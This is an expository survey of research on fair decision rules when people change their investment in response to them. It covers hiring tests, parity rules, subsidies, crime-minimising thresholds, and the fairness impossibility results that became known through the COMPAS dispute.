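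Suppose applicants take a written test and an oral test. The written test identifies qualified W's perfectly but gives no information about B's, and the oral test does the reverse. The employer must weight the two scores the same way for everyone, and accepts applicants whose total is above average. The job is worth 0.8 to applicants, and the cost of investing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. If the two tests count equally, each group has a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%, so 40% of each group invests.

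Suppose slightly more W's than B's happen to qualify one year. If the employer gains more from a qualified worker than it loses from an unqualified one, its most profitable rule puts all the weight on the written test. Then 80% of W's invest and no B's do. If slightly more B's had qualified instead, the outcomes would have been reversed. If the employer loses more from an unqualified worker than it gains from a qualified one, it prefers the test suited to the less qualified group, and the rule alternates between the two tests.

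Separate rules solve the problem in this example. The employer judges W's by the written test and B's by the oral one, and 80% of each group invests. Liu and colleagues prove that when some rule identifies the qualified members of each group perfectly, separate rules never reduce either group's qualified share.

When no rule is perfect, separate rules for each group can do harm because the decision-maker can hold a group it doubts to a higher standard, as in Coate and Loury's model. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this in a simulation that used American credit scores from 2003. When costs were spread evenly, separate rules raised the qualified share among white and Asian people and lowered it among black and Hispanic people, though by less than three percentage points. With other distributions of costs, the differences were large and depended on where each group started.

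Subsidising investment was a more reliable remedy in their model. Lowering one group's costs always creates an equilibrium in which more of its members are qualified, but the group does not always reach it. In the simulation, very large subsidies set off a cycle that lowered the group's average, and they sometimes reduced investment by other groups.

The subsidy also has to help people acquire skill. Liu and colleagues contrast their result with research on gaming, where applicants raise their scores without improving their qualifications, for instance through test coaching. Subsidies for gaming can hurt the group that receives them.

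### Where parity does better

In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) found that demographic parity can lead to lasting equality if it applies only when workers enter the labor market. In their model, workers start in a temporary market, where firms must hire the same share of each group, and then move to a permanent market, where firms are free to hire based on past performance.

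The groups have the same distribution of ability, but investing costs more for members of the group with the worse reputation, perhaps because they have fewer resources and contacts. Firms therefore set a lower investment requirement for that group in the temporary market. Under parity, firms hire the same share of each group, so the people hired from the two groups have the same distribution of ability. As more members of the disadvantaged group do well at work, its reputation improves, and investing becomes cheaper for the next generation. The two groups' requirements converge, and eventually firms would hire equal shares without the rule.

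Firms do not patronize workers in this model because they can see how much each worker has invested. A lower requirement reduces the investment a worker needs, but a worker who invests nothing still gets no benefit. Hu and Chen's result therefore applies best to jobs where the investment is easy to verify, such as a licence or a completed course, and where disadvantaged workers face a higher cost of obtaining it.

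A fixed number of places can also help bring the groups' average effort closer together. According to *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, demographic parity tends to have this effect when the reward is large. The previously underrepresented group usually works harder under the rule, and the other group works less hard.

But employers can also comply with parity by hiring fewer people. In simulations reported in *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025), the best policy under parity left places empty when the groups differed greatly.

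In the models so far, people respond to their chances of acceptance. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, looked instead at what happens to people after a decision. Someone who gets a loan may build a business and become better able to repay the next one, or may feel less need to be careful. Zhang and colleagues assigned probabilities to becoming or staying qualified after an acceptance or a rejection, without modeling the reasoning behind people's responses.

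Suppose a decision-maker lowers a group's threshold, so that it accepts 90% of qualified members instead of 80%, and 50% of unqualified members instead of 30%. Becoming qualified now raises a member's chance of acceptance by 40 percentage points instead of 50, so members have less incentive to make the effort.

| | Unqualified people who become qualified, if accepted / rejected | Qualified people who stay qualified, if accepted / rejected | Long-run qualified share, old → new threshold |
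|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance helps | 30% / 10% | 90% / 70% | 53% → 63% |
| Acceptance breeds complacency | 10% / 30% | 70% / 90% | 48% → 42% |

Zhang and colleagues study groups whose scores are equally informative but who respond differently to decisions. They prove that demographic parity and equality of opportunity both narrow the long-run gap in qualifications if acceptance improves people's qualifications, and widen it if acceptance makes people complacent. If the groups would have ended up equal without a fairness rule but their scores have different distributions, either rule creates a gap. These results apply when there is a single equilibrium, so they do not cover the self-confirming stereotypes that Coate and Loury studied.

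Support after acceptance makes demographic parity safer. A lender who offers training along with a loan, for example, makes it more likely that the loan helps the borrower.

### Rules designed with the response in mind

A firm or government that publishes its scoring rule and sticks to it can choose the rule for its effect on effort. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, asked which rule minimises crime when people weigh the gains from crime against the chance of punishment. In their model, some groups have worse legal opportunities, so more of their members would commit crimes under any rule, but the crime-minimising rule still applies the same threshold to the evidence for every group, which equalises the odds.

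The same reason applies to hiring. Employers who believe that fewer B's are qualified can guess more accurately by holding them to a higher standard. But an individual B cannot change the group's average, so a standard that depends on it distorts the individual's reward for investing. If the aim is to get as many people as possible to invest, each group should face the standard ŝ, where TPR − FPR is greatest. That standard depends only on the test, not on anyone's costs.

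In the earlier smooth example, B's had higher costs than W's. If employers in that example commit to a standard of 1/2 for everyone, 83% of W's and 67% of B's invest, compared with 70% and 62.5% without any policy and 72% and 42% under a quota. Employers also earn more on each group than they did without any policy. But the commitment is hard to keep, because once 83% of W's are qualified, an employer would profit by lowering the standard for them to about 0.17, and workers who expected that would invest less.

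Jung and colleagues extend the result to cases where the police decide whom to inspect. The adjudicator should then equalise error rates among the people inspected. The result need not hold when the evidence is more accurate for one group than for another, but they give extra conditions under which it does.

The outcome also depends on what the designer wants. *Classification in Equilibrium* shows that a designer who cares only about accuracy may prefer a rule that discourages effort. Suppose 10% of a group would comply with a requirement without any reward. A classifier that rejects everybody is right about 90% of them. Now suppose it accepts only people with the very lowest scores, who make up 2% of those who do not comply and hardly any of those who do. If rewarding low scores cuts compliance to 6%, the classifier is right about 92% of the group. A designer could apply such a rule to one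 group and a normal one to another, and both would count as accurate. The paper sets out conditions on the designer's aims that rule this out.

The warning is useful because accuracy is a common goal in machine learning, although a real designer would adopt a rule that favours the worst scores only on purpose or by oversight. Unusual rules are easier to justify when people can cheat. If people can pay to imitate the qualified, the best rule may accept only a middle band of scores.

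### Unequal costs and unequal stakes

Equalised odds gives both groups the same incentive to invest, but if one group has higher costs, fewer of its members will invest. This creates a well-known conflict with predictive parity, the rule that acceptance must be equally strong evidence of skill for each group. In the example where everyone faces a standard of 1/2, the odds are equal, but 94% of accepted W's are qualified compared with only 86% of accepted B's, so acceptance is weaker evidence of skill for a B.

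Several researchers proved between 2016 and 2017 that, outside special cases, no classifier can satisfy both rules when the groups have different shares of qualified people. The conflict became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the program's error rates differed between black and white defendants, and the program's maker replied that the scores were equally accurate for both.

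Those proofs take the share of each group that is qualified as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let these shares respond to the rule and found a way to avoid the conflict. They first equalise the true-positive and false-positive rates, adding randomness where necessary. They then change how much people gain from acceptance until the same share of each group complies.

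In the example, B's costs range up to 1.25 and W's up to 1. If the good job is worth a quarter more to B's than to W's, 83% of both groups invest. Both groups then have the same error rates, 67% of each get the good job, and 94% of those who get it are qualified. Equalised odds, demographic parity and predictive parity therefore all hold.

The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different people. An employer bound by equal-pay rules could not raise the wage for B's alone, so the extra reward would have to come from elsewhere, such as the payments to workers that Coate and Loury considered. Their payments could end once the stereotype had gone, but payments to offset a difference in costs would have to continue for as long as that difference did.

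Penn and Patty show that when one group's costs of complying are higher throughout the distribution, the two groups comply equally only if their stakes differ. Otherwise, some reward offered to both groups produces equal compliance, though it may not be a desirable one. In one of their examples, costs average 0 in one group and 1 in the other, but vary twice as much in the group with the lower average. Offering both groups the same large reward can then bring compliance to 84% in each. In another example, the group with less variable costs has an average of −1, so most of its members would comply without a reward. Equal stakes then produce equal compliance only if the reward goes to people who do not comply, and compliance falls to 16% in both groups.
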